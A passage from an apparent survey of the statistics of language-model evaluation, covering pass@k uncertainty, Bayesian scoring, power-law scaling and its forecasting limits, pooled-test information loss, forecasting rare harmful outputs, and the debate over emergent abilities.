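They illustrate this with a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean pass rate was 0.4825. Its standard error was 0.073 when calculated with attempts grouped by task, and 0.025 when all 400 attempts were treated as independent. The smaller figure would be about right for 400 different tasks with one attempt each, but here it is too small by a factor of nearly three. With success probabilities drawn this way, even unlimited attempts at 20 tasks would leave an expected standard error of about 0.065.

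The appropriate standard error depends on the claim. A claim about the score on these 20 tasks only has to account for noise from the attempts, which was about 0.020 in the simulation. The same kind of noise causes scores to differ between repeated runs on a fixed benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. A claim about tasks of this kind in general needs the larger standard error, which includes noise from the choice of tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels part of that noise, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other.

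The number of tasks matters a great deal when k equals n, because each task then contributes only a zero or a one. The pass@20 that Li and colleagues measured for Qwen3.8-27B on 507 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 30 tasks, the size of many mathematics benchmarks, the same score would have a standard error of about 5.6 points.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) calculated 95% confidence intervals for 20 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using five attempts per problem. The intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, mainly because there were few problems and attempts. All contained the value measured with 80 attempts. This is a fairly weak test, because the intervals also allow for a different choice of problems, while the 80 attempts were at the same 30 problems.

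### A Bayesian alternative

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing pass@k with an estimate of the success probability itself, reported with its uncertainty. They argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few attempts. They also object that its variance has no closed form, so evaluators must approximate it by resampling their data, but the subset-overlap formula provides a closed form.

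The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what the evaluator assumes about p, the probability that an attempt passes, before seeing any results. It mostly uses a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c passes in n attempts, Bayes' rule updates this prior to a posterior distribution, Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), with mean (c + 1)/(n + 2). After ten failures, the posterior mean is 0.083 with a standard deviation of 0.077, which is more sensible than an estimate of zero with no uncertainty. A model's score is the average of the posterior means over all tasks. The posterior variances give a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the prior is right. The method also covers graders that give partial credit, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta to more than two outcomes.

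When applied separately to each task, the uniform prior favors average success rates near 0.5. With 30 tasks, it implies a 95% probability, before any attempts, that the model's average success rate lies between about 0.40 and 0.60. A model that passes 90% of the tasks with one attempt each gets a posterior mean of only 0.63. The effect shrinks with more attempts, and at 80 per task the posterior mean is 0.89. Hariri and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of attempts, the score is an increasing linear function of the average pass rate. The prior therefore does not change rankings, and their ranking is always the same as the ranking by pass@1.

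The method adds an interval around each model's score. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap, but their experiments use a less strict rule, which treats neighbouring models as tied when the gap between their scores is less than 1.645 times the standard deviation of that gap. With 80 attempts per problem, this rule sorted 20 models into 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025 and into 13 or 14 on three other sets of competition problems. The intervals cover only the noise from attempts. In the simulation with 20 tasks, such a calculation would give a standard error of about 0.020 and leave out the much larger uncertainty about other tasks.

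Detecting a small difference between models takes many attempts, even on fixed tasks. Hariri and colleagues simulated models as sets of 30 weighted coins. Two of the models had average success probabilities of 0.608 and 0.621. After 80 attempts per coin, the simulated scores ranked these two correctly 83.7% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per coin.

They also tried using an older model's results as the prior for its successor. This improved the ranking of simulated models when the new versions had few attempts. But a prior containing many old attempts eventually made the ranking worse than a uniform prior did.

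### How stable the rankings are

Hariri and colleagues compared the methods on 11 real models by measuring how many attempts per problem each method needed before its ranking matched the final ranking from 80 attempts and stopped changing. On HMMT, an American mathematics tournament, the Bayesian score needed 44.2 attempts on average, against about 69.5 for the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. On BrUMO, another contest, the figures were 27.1 and about 48.5. On AIME 2025, neither the Bayesian score nor pass@k produced a stable ranking within 80 attempts, according to the paper's main text, although a figure caption describes the Bayesian ranking as converging. With 20 models, no method reached a stable ranking on any of the four problem sets.

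The comparison favours the Bayesian score because every method had to match the Bayesian ranking after 80 attempts, which is the ranking by average accuracy. A metric that measures something else will take longer to match that ranking, and may never do so. In the later study of 20 models, the rankings by pass@2 and by accuracy still differed on the hardest set after 80 attempts, so some of the slow convergence probably reflects a real difference between the metrics rather than noise. A fairer test of stability would compare the early pass@k ranking with the pass@k ranking after 80 attempts.

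Other results from 2026 suggest that the choice of method often matters little. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods, including voting rules and the rating systems used in chess. With all 80 attempts, the methods' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy on the four problem sets, and 19 to 34 methods gave exactly the same order. The methods that disagreed most were a few voting rules and those that give more weight to hard problems.

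With one attempt per problem, 21 methods, including the simple average, tied for the best result on the hardest set, with a correlation of 0.790. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four sets into 120 problems, the same 21 methods reached 0.865. A more elaborate method, which used each model's answer at temperature zero as a prior, reduced the variation between single-attempt rankings by 16 to 52% and was the most accurate on three of the four sets. On the pooled problems, however, its correlation was only 0.786, because answers at temperature zero can favour different models from answers drawn at random.

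In *Scorio.jl*, Hariri, Hinczewski and Chaudhary (2026) found even closer agreement in simulated data. With 500 tasks and a single attempt at each, every method they tested except Elo had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the true order of 11 simulated models. Elo, the chess rating system, had a correlation of 0.62 because its ratings depend on the order in which it processes the results. In a second simulation, they ranked models by the first 32 of 64 attempts and compared this with the Bayesian ranking from all 64. The correlation was 0.989 for the average and 0.985 for pass@k.

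These simulations make agreement easy. In the first one, the models differ only in a single level of ability, so a better model has a higher p on every task. True pass@k therefore ranks the models in the same order for every k, and a pair like models A and B in the earlier example cannot occur. The three studies also share several authors, so they are not independent. They support using the plain average to rank models by accuracy, but they give little reason to expect that ranking to hold for pass@k at large k.

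A stable ranking by p doesn't make pass@k unnecessary, because average accuracy doesn't determine pass@k, no matter how precisely an evaluator measures that accuracy. Milletarì and Kundu cite the Bayesian proposal without arguing against it, but they conclude that success on a single attempt, success with retries and repeated success "answer different questions", and that none of the three metrics can replace the others.

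A posterior for p can give an estimate of pass@k, but that estimate depends heavily on the prior. After n failures, a uniform prior gives an expected pass@k of k/(n + k + 1). For ten failures and k = 10, that is 0.48, while the subset estimate is zero. Most of the difference comes from the prior. Tironi and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the prior from the benchmark. They fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the pass counts of all tasks together, and calculate pass@k, pass^k and their confidence intervals from the fitted distribution.

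They tested this on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. When the number of attempts, n, was at least k, the subset estimate was more accurate than the fitted mixture in all six comparisons. They recommend the subset estimate in that case, and the mixture for k greater than n and for confidence intervals.

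## How pass@k grows with more attempts, and how far it can be predicted

If an evaluator has made fewer than k attempts on each task, any pass@k figure is a forecast. Researchers began making these forecasts after pass@k curves from some very large sets of attempts turned out to be surprisingly regular.

### The first large measurements

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 attempts per task from open models on two sets of mathematics word problems, one set of formal proofs and one set of competitive programming problems. They also made 250 attempts at each of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of these issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Going from one attempt to 10,000 raised the share of programming problems solved by the small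 model Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%, and the share of competition problems in MATH solved by the even smaller Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57%. None of the Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Pass@k often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. Brown and colleagues described the curves with the formula

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)),

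where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the formula says that the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, is about a × k^(−b). This is a power law, in which each doubling of k multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. The formula fitted most of the curves well, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs clearly departed from it.

Models from the same family had pass@k curves of similar shape, shifted sideways when plotted on a logarithmic scale of k. We would expect this if a better model's p is higher by about the same factor on every hard task, since pass@k depends on the product pk when p is small. A model with p three times as high on every hard task would then need a third as many attempts to reach the same pass@k.

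These gains depend on a grader that can pick out the correct attempt. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) chose the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### Why an average of exponentials can follow a power law

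The power law is puzzling because the failure rate on a single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* checked this on the MATH results of the Pythia models and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all problems followed a power law.

This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose single-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and most of the unsolved ones have p around 1/k or lower. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many tasks have a very small p.

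Suppose the tasks in a benchmark have single-attempt success probabilities p spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). For a single task with p = 0.5, the failure rate is 0.5^k. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but after ten attempts the failure rate is 9.1% for the benchmark and 0.1% for the single task. After 100 attempts, it is still 1% for the benchmark but about 10⁻³⁰ for the single task.

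The uniform distribution is a special case of the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many tasks near p = 0. To find the average failure rate, one multiplies the density by (1 − p)^k and integrates. The multiplication only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the answer is a ratio of two normalising constants:

average failure rate = B(α, β + k)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)].

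Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and B(α, β) is Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β). For large k the last ratio approaches k^(−α), which gives

average failure rate ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

The exponent depends only on α, because only tasks with p near 0 affect how the average failure rate falls at large k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation for any distribution whose density near zero is c × p^(α−1). Substituting z = pk turns the factor (1 − p)^k into (1 − z/k)^k, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows, so the average failure rate approaches cΓ(α) × k^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves the converse, that under mild conditions a power law at large k requires a density of this form near zero.

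The same argument explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception in earlier research on how often harmful requests succeeded over many attempts. Most of the curves followed power laws, but the curve for this model rose faster because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of requests with a tiny p to slow the average down. More generally, a power law cannot continue forever on a fixed set of tasks. Once k is far above 1/p for the hardest task the model can solve, the failure rate drops exponentially towards the share of tasks with p = 0.

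*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted the Beta formula to Brown and colleagues' curves, with an extra factor for the highest pass@k a model can reach. The typical exponent was about 0.35, so halving the number of unsolved tasks takes about seven times as many attempts, compared with twice as many for a uniform distribution.

Levi also obtained a good fit at large k by assuming instead that every task has the same success probability but attempts are correlated, so that later attempts count for less and less. Since both assumptions fit, we cannot tell from a pass@k curve alone why it has its shape. The results for individual tasks favour the explanation based on difficulty, since p varies widely between tasks and Bay and Yearick found attempts at the same mathematics problem to be very nearly independent.

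### Forecasting from a fitted distribution

The simplest way to forecast pass@k is to measure it for small k and extend the curve. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several statistical problems with this method. Ordinary regression assumes independent data points with equal noise, but the estimates for different k come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. The curve also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k larger than those measured.

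For example, suppose p is uniform on 90% of tasks and follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1 on the other 10%, which are harder. The failure rate is 53% for one attempt and 14% for ten. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through these two points predicts 0.9% for 1,000 attempts. The correct figure is 2.4%, because by then nearly all the failures come from the harder group, whose failure rate falls much more slowly.

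Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the distribution of p. They assume that it is a Beta distribution, choose the α and β that make the observed pass counts across all tasks most likely, and then apply the formula for the average failure rate to any k. This method, called a beta-binomial fit, uses the pass counts directly, so a task with no passes in 20 attempts is treated as evidence of a low p, not as impossible. The fit also works when some tasks have had more attempts than others.

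Kazdan and colleagues use this freedom to make more attempts at hard tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest passes so far or, if several are tied, to the one among them with the fewest attempts. Extra attempts at easy tasks add little, because pass@1,000 is almost the same whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. They also work out the best allocation for a simpler estimator, which puts each task's observed pass rate into the formula. The ideal number of attempts is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000. Their own rule doesn't require knowing p, but it can't distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones, so once every solvable task has a pass, all remaining attempts go to the impossible ones.

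They tested the method on existing results for programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts per task as the ground truth. The forecasts used far fewer attempts, for example 10,000 in total across one or two hundred tasks. Their method came closest to the ground truth across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. An older method, which sorts the observed pass rates into bins before fitting a Beta distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

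Curve fitting did worst and often predicted pass rates above 100%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to curve fitting, because the regression that Kazdan and colleagues describe fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k, whereas the formula of Brown and colleagues can never exceed 100%. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the allocation rule, because the other methods received the same number of attempts on every task. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's effect is hard to isolate in these datasets.

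A simulation tested the effects of the better fit and of spending more attempts on hard tasks separately. It used 256 attempts in total on 64 tasks with uniformly distributed p to forecast pass@1,000. With equal numbers of attempts per task, the root mean squared error was about 17 percentage points for the older method and 0.4 for the beta-binomial fit. Spending more attempts on hard tasks reduced these errors to about 5 and 0.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the better fit. However, the simulation was an easy test for the beta-binomial fit, because a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution and the method's main assumption was therefore exactly true.

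Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, tested how well the assumption holds for real models. They used Brown and colleagues' 10,000 attempts per task to calculate the results expected from 64 attempts per task on an unlimited number of similar tasks, then fitted a beta-binomial model to those results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the model predicted that 8.7% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 6.6% in the full data. For the 70B version of Llama 3, it predicted 4.3% on MATH and 72.3% on CodeContests, compared with 3.0% and 68.1% in the full data.

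The largest relative error was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the full data gave 0.21%. Nearly all of the failures came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. A smooth Beta distribution fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to such an outlier. The error hardly matters for a benchmark score, since pass@1,000 is above 99.7% either way, but an error by a factor of about 200 would matter a great deal in a forecast of a rare accident.

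### What n attempts per task leave undetermined

Even a perfect statistical method could not remove this kind of error. The average failure rate after k attempts is the mean of (1 − p)^k over tasks. Multiplying this out gives an expression that depends on the first k moments of p (the means of p, p² and so on up to p^k). Singh and Singh show that n attempts per task determine only the first n moments. These are enough to calculate pass@1 to pass@n, but pass@k for larger k also depends on higher moments, which the data do not determine.

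Two benchmarks with very different distributions of p can therefore look identical. The first column of the table shows a benchmark where p is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second shows one where half of the tasks have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789.

| Attempts (k) | Failure rate, uniform p | Failure rate, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
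| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | below 0.00000001% |

An evaluator who makes three attempts per task would find the same share of tasks with zero, one, two and three passes in both cases, no matter how many tasks the benchmark had, even though the failure rate follows a power law in one case and falls exponentially in the other. Singh and Singh construct such a pair for 64 attempts per task, and prove that one exists for any number of attempts n and any k larger than n. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the known moments more precise, but estimating higher moments requires more attempts per task.

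One exception is a model whose attempts at each task always either all pass or all fail. The mean of p(1 − p) is then zero, so every p is 0 or 1 and pass@k is the same for every k. In most cases, though, pass@k has a range of possible values. Singh and Singh find the ends of this range by looking for the distributions with the highest and lowest failure rates among those that match the first n moments. For n = 16, each of these extreme distributions puts all the tasks at just nine values of p. The one with the highest failure rate includes some tasks with p = 0, and the one with the lowest includes some with p = 1.

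The next table shows these ranges for the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The second column is calculated from the pass rates in all 10,000 attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts per task | Range from 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
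| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Going from 16 to 64 attempts per task greatly narrows the ranges. The tasks that make prediction hardest have p between about 1/k and 1/n. They rarely pass in n attempts, so their p is hard to estimate, but many of them will pass within k attempts. Singh and Singh show by simulation that the width of the range depends on both the number of such tasks and the rest of the distribution, including how much p varies among the easy tasks.

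These ranges assume that the evaluator knows the moments exactly, as if the benchmark had unlimited tasks. With about 128 tasks and 16 attempts each, a deliberately simple 95% confidence interval, based only on the number of tasks without a pass, runs from practically zero to about 42% for the first row. A better method would give a narrower interval. Some uncertainty remains even after 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no pass. Treating their p as exactly zero gives the 71.3% in the table, while allowing for a small positive p gives 67.8%.

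More flexible models of p, such as the mixture that Tironi and colleagues fit, have the same limit. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, also pools information across tasks by fitting a distribution. When k is greater than n, such methods fill in the missing moments by assumption. The assumption may be good, and Singh and Singh do not object to power laws or Beta models as such. They recommend reporting direct estimates, the range compatible with the data, and model-based forecasts separately, and testing the forecasts on attempts not used in the fit.

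A rough forecast of pass@k can be good enough for some decisions, such as how large a model to train. Roberts and colleagues fitted their Beta-based forecast to 106 small models, along with a second forecast that added a power-law term in k to a standard formula for a model's prediction error. A smaller model can make more attempts on a fixed computing budget, and under both forecasts the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than the usual rule for a single attempt would give. Roberts and colleagues then trained models of this kind, which did perform better under a fixed budget for attempts.

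### Rare harmful outputs

The same arithmetic applies when a "pass" is something the developer wants to avoid. If a model produces a harmful output once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which studies how often models reproduce text from their training data, if an output has a small probability p on each attempt, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In this example, that is three million uses.

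In actual use, people send many different queries, and p varies between them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If each of n queries receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

A few unusual queries often account for most of this risk. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a p of 0.5 and the rest have a p of zero. A test with 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of including no dangerous queries. A set of 100,000 will include about ten, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99%.

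Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest probabilities among a large number of queries. They measure p for each of a few hundred or thousand test queries and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score follows a nearly straight line at the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, those ten scores cover roughly the top 1% to 0.1%, and the line gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, the level of the worst query in 100,000. To forecast the overall risk, they draw values of p at random from the measured distribution and its extended tail.

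In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. A single calculation can measure a p of one in a billion, so this method avoids the limit on what can be learned about each query from pass counts. They still have to assume the straight line continues beyond the test queries.

The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been much further off. A simpler method, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution of scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates of risk are more dangerous than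 overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

The line is based on only ten queries, so a different set of test queries can change the forecast a lot. The probability of one specific text is also only a proxy for the chance of any useful harmful answer. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive in use. People who adapt their requests after each refusal break that assumption, so the true risk could be much higher than the forecast.

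## What a pass-or-fail score keeps and loses when quality changes gradually

### One change in three metrics

Retraining a model or rewriting its prompt usually changes its success probability p slightly on many tasks. The table shows three such changes on a single task.

| Change in p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 60% to 50% | 99.99% to 99.90% | 0.6% to 0.1% |
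| 0.01 to 0.02 | 1% to 2% | 9.6% to 18.3% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 to 0.95 | 99% to 95% | practically 100% | 90% to 60% |

When p falls from 0.60 to 0.50, pass@1 drops by 10 points, but pass@10 drops by less than 0.1 point because ten attempts almost never all fail at either value. Pass^10 doesn't show the decline clearly either, because it was already close to zero. It drops by only half a point, although ten successes in a row become six times rarer.

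On a mixed benchmark, pass@1 and pass@10 can move in opposite directions. If p falls from 0.60 to 0.50 on half of the tasks and rises from 0.01 to 0.02 on the other half, pass@1 falls from 30.5% to 26%, while pass@10 rises from 54.8% to 59.1%.

### How much one yes-or-no result reveals about p

Some evaluators record only whether a task was solved within k attempts, not how many attempts passed. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure what this discards. With plenty of data, the smallest variance an estimate of p can achieve is one divided by the Fisher information, so halving the information doubles that minimum.

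If an event has probability P, and P depends on p, then observing once whether the event happens gives information about p equal to

(dP/dp)² / [P(1 − P)].

A steep slope dP/dp helps because a small difference in p then produces a large difference in P. The denominator is the variance of the yes-or-no result, which acts as noise. For a single attempt, P is just p and the slope is 1, so the information is 1/[p(1 − p)]. An evaluator who records all k outcomes separately gets k times as much, k/[p(1 − p)].

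If the evaluator records only whether at least one of the k attempts passed, P is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Substituting these gives

k²(1 − p)^(k−2) / [1 − (1 − p)^k],

and dividing by k/[p(1 − p)] gives the share of the information that is left:

share kept = kp(1 − p)^(k−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^k].

The share is the probability that exactly one of the k attempts passes, divided by the probability that at least one does. It is therefore the chance that a recorded success came from a single passing attempt. On a hard task a second pass is unlikely, so "at least one" nearly always means "exactly one" and the score loses very little information, whereas on an easy task it could mean anything from one pass to ten.

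| p | Share kept when k = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.2% |

At p = 0.5, the share of information kept is exactly 10/1,023. An evaluator who makes 1,023 attempts in groups of ten, recording only whether each group had at least one pass, learns about as much as one who makes ten attempts and records each outcome. The same formula, with p and 1 − p exchanged, applies to a record of whether all k attempts passed, which keeps 96% of the information at p = 0.99 and 1% at p = 0.5.

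This loss increases the number of attempts needed to detect a change. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.60 to 0.50 at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator who records every outcome needs about 385 attempts before the change and the same number after it. An evaluator who records only one yes-or-no result for every ten attempts needs roughly 110,000 before and after.

Detecting the rise from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about 2,300 attempts with pass@1 and 2,400 with pass@10, even though pass@10 changes almost nine times as much. The larger change doesn't help on a single task, because each yes-or-no result for pass@10 uses ten attempts and is noisier than the outcome of one attempt.

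### The same problem in blood tests and mosquitoes

Epidemiologists face this loss when they pool samples. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples and testing the mixture for syphilis, so that one negative result could clear a whole group. Researchers who study mosquito-borne viruses crush several insects together and test them as one sample. A positive result shows that at least one insect carried the virus, but not how many did. The number of insects in the sample corresponds to k, the number of attempts, and the share of infected insects corresponds to p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

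*An examination of the generalised pooled binomial distribution and its information properties* (O'Neill and McLure, 2021) gives a formula for the information that each sampled individual contributes when tested in a pool. If the test makes no errors, dividing the result for a pool of k by the result for a pool of one gives exactly the share derived above. O'Neill and McLure also prove that the information per individual always falls as the pool grows, and that the loss is greatest when infection is common.

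Pooling can still be worthwhile because it reduces the number of tests. In *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*, Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht (2021) calculate how many tests are needed to measure an infection rate of 3% to within 0.2 percentage points. Testing people one by one takes 29,100 tests. Pools of 50 take only 1,349 tests, but require samples from 67,450 people. With pools of 200, nearly every pool is positive, so the laboratory needs 10,378 tests and samples from more than two million people.

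When samples are pooled and tested together, the best pool size is about 1.59 divided by −log(1 − p), where p is the chance that any one sample is positive. Around 80% of pools of that size test positive. If p is instead the chance that one attempt succeeds, the same formula gives the number of attempts, k, for which a single yes-or-no result is most informative. This k is about 2 for p = 0.5, 15 for p = 0.1 and 160 for p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, one yes-or-no result for 160 attempts gives about as much information as 65 attempts recorded separately.

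Merging several outcomes into one pass-or-fail result is a good trade for a laboratory that pays by the test, but usually a bad one for an AI evaluator. A grader normally has to mark every attempt separately, so merging the outcomes afterwards saves no grading.

### When the counts exist but only the score is public

Many evaluators keep the number of passes on each task but publish only pass@k, so their readers see a summary of the results.

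Suppose a system passes a task 60 times in 100 attempts, and a later version passes it 50 times in 100. The standard estimates of pass@10 are 99.995% and 99.941%, which both round to 100%. With enough decimal places, a reader could work out the exact counts from the estimates, but rounding to whole percentages removes that information. The evaluator can restore it by releasing the counts, which isn't possible if only one yes-or-no result was recorded per group of attempts.

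A benchmark average loses more detail, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. Milletarì and Kundu compare it to coarse-graining in physics, such as treating a fluid as a continuous substance and ignoring its individual particles.

Publishing the whole curve of estimates, from pass@1 to pass@n, restores much of the detail. A reader can use it to calculate how many tasks had no passes, one pass, two passes and so on, but not which tasks these were. Singh and Singh draw the same distinction between pooled counts and counts labelled by task. With labelled counts from two versions of a model, a reader can check whether a particular task became harder, even if another became easier by the same amount.

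### Smooth improvement that looks sudden

The success probability p can itself rise unevenly as a system gradually improves. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and the system gets each step right with probability s, independently of the others. Then p = s¹⁰. This is the same curve as pass^10, except that the ten successes are steps within one attempt.

| Chance of getting one step right (s) | Average share of steps right | pass@1 | pass@100 |
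|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | practically 100% |

If s rises steadily from one model to the next, a score with partial credit rises steadily too, but pass@1 stays near zero for several models and then climbs quickly. On a test with 100 such tasks, the first two models in the table would probably both score zero, which would hide the improvement between them. Pass@100 shows this early progress, but it also rises steeply and reaches its ceiling while nine in ten single attempts still fail.

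The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports a well-known case from 2022. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If each answer has three digits and errors in them are independent, the models' chances of getting a single digit right are 22%, 43% and 93%. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the chance per digit rises fairly steadily, while most of the rise in the score comes between the two largest models.

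### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples. The idea raised safety concerns because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the choice of metric. They tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same outputs in two ways. With exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, performance on longer answers jumped at the largest model. With token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change to correct the answer,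 performance improved smoothly as the models got larger. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was right slightly more often than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under exact match or under a multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. For the LaMDA family of models, some jumps disappeared when the Brier score replaced the multiple-choice grade. The Brier score measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

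This shows convincingly that a metric can create a jump, but it is weaker evidence that metrics created all of them. At the time, OpenAI offered public access to only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth line through the four points can't rule out a jump between them.

Berti and colleagues add that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. An answer of 2,724 instead of 9,724 is off by 7,000 but only one edit away from correct. They also consider the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence too strict. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would have an emergence score of 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100. Wei and colleagues had also found jumps on a few tasks, including French–English translation and modular arithmetic, even when answers received partial credit.

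Another objection is that someone who needs a correct sum gets little from an answer with four of its five digits right. Even if s improved smoothly, the answers still became useful suddenly.

### Measuring very small success probabilities

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made that objection in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They kept the strict metric and tried to measure p precisely when it is tiny. Their method, PassUntil, repeats a task until r attempts have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimate of p is r/K. They stop after 100,000 attempts if fewer than r have passed.

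The method uses few attempts on easy tasks and many on hard ones. It also keeps information that a yes-or-no record loses, because K is the number of failures before each success. Ignoring the limit, each attempt provides as much information as it would if the evaluator ran a fixed number of attempts and recorded every outcome.

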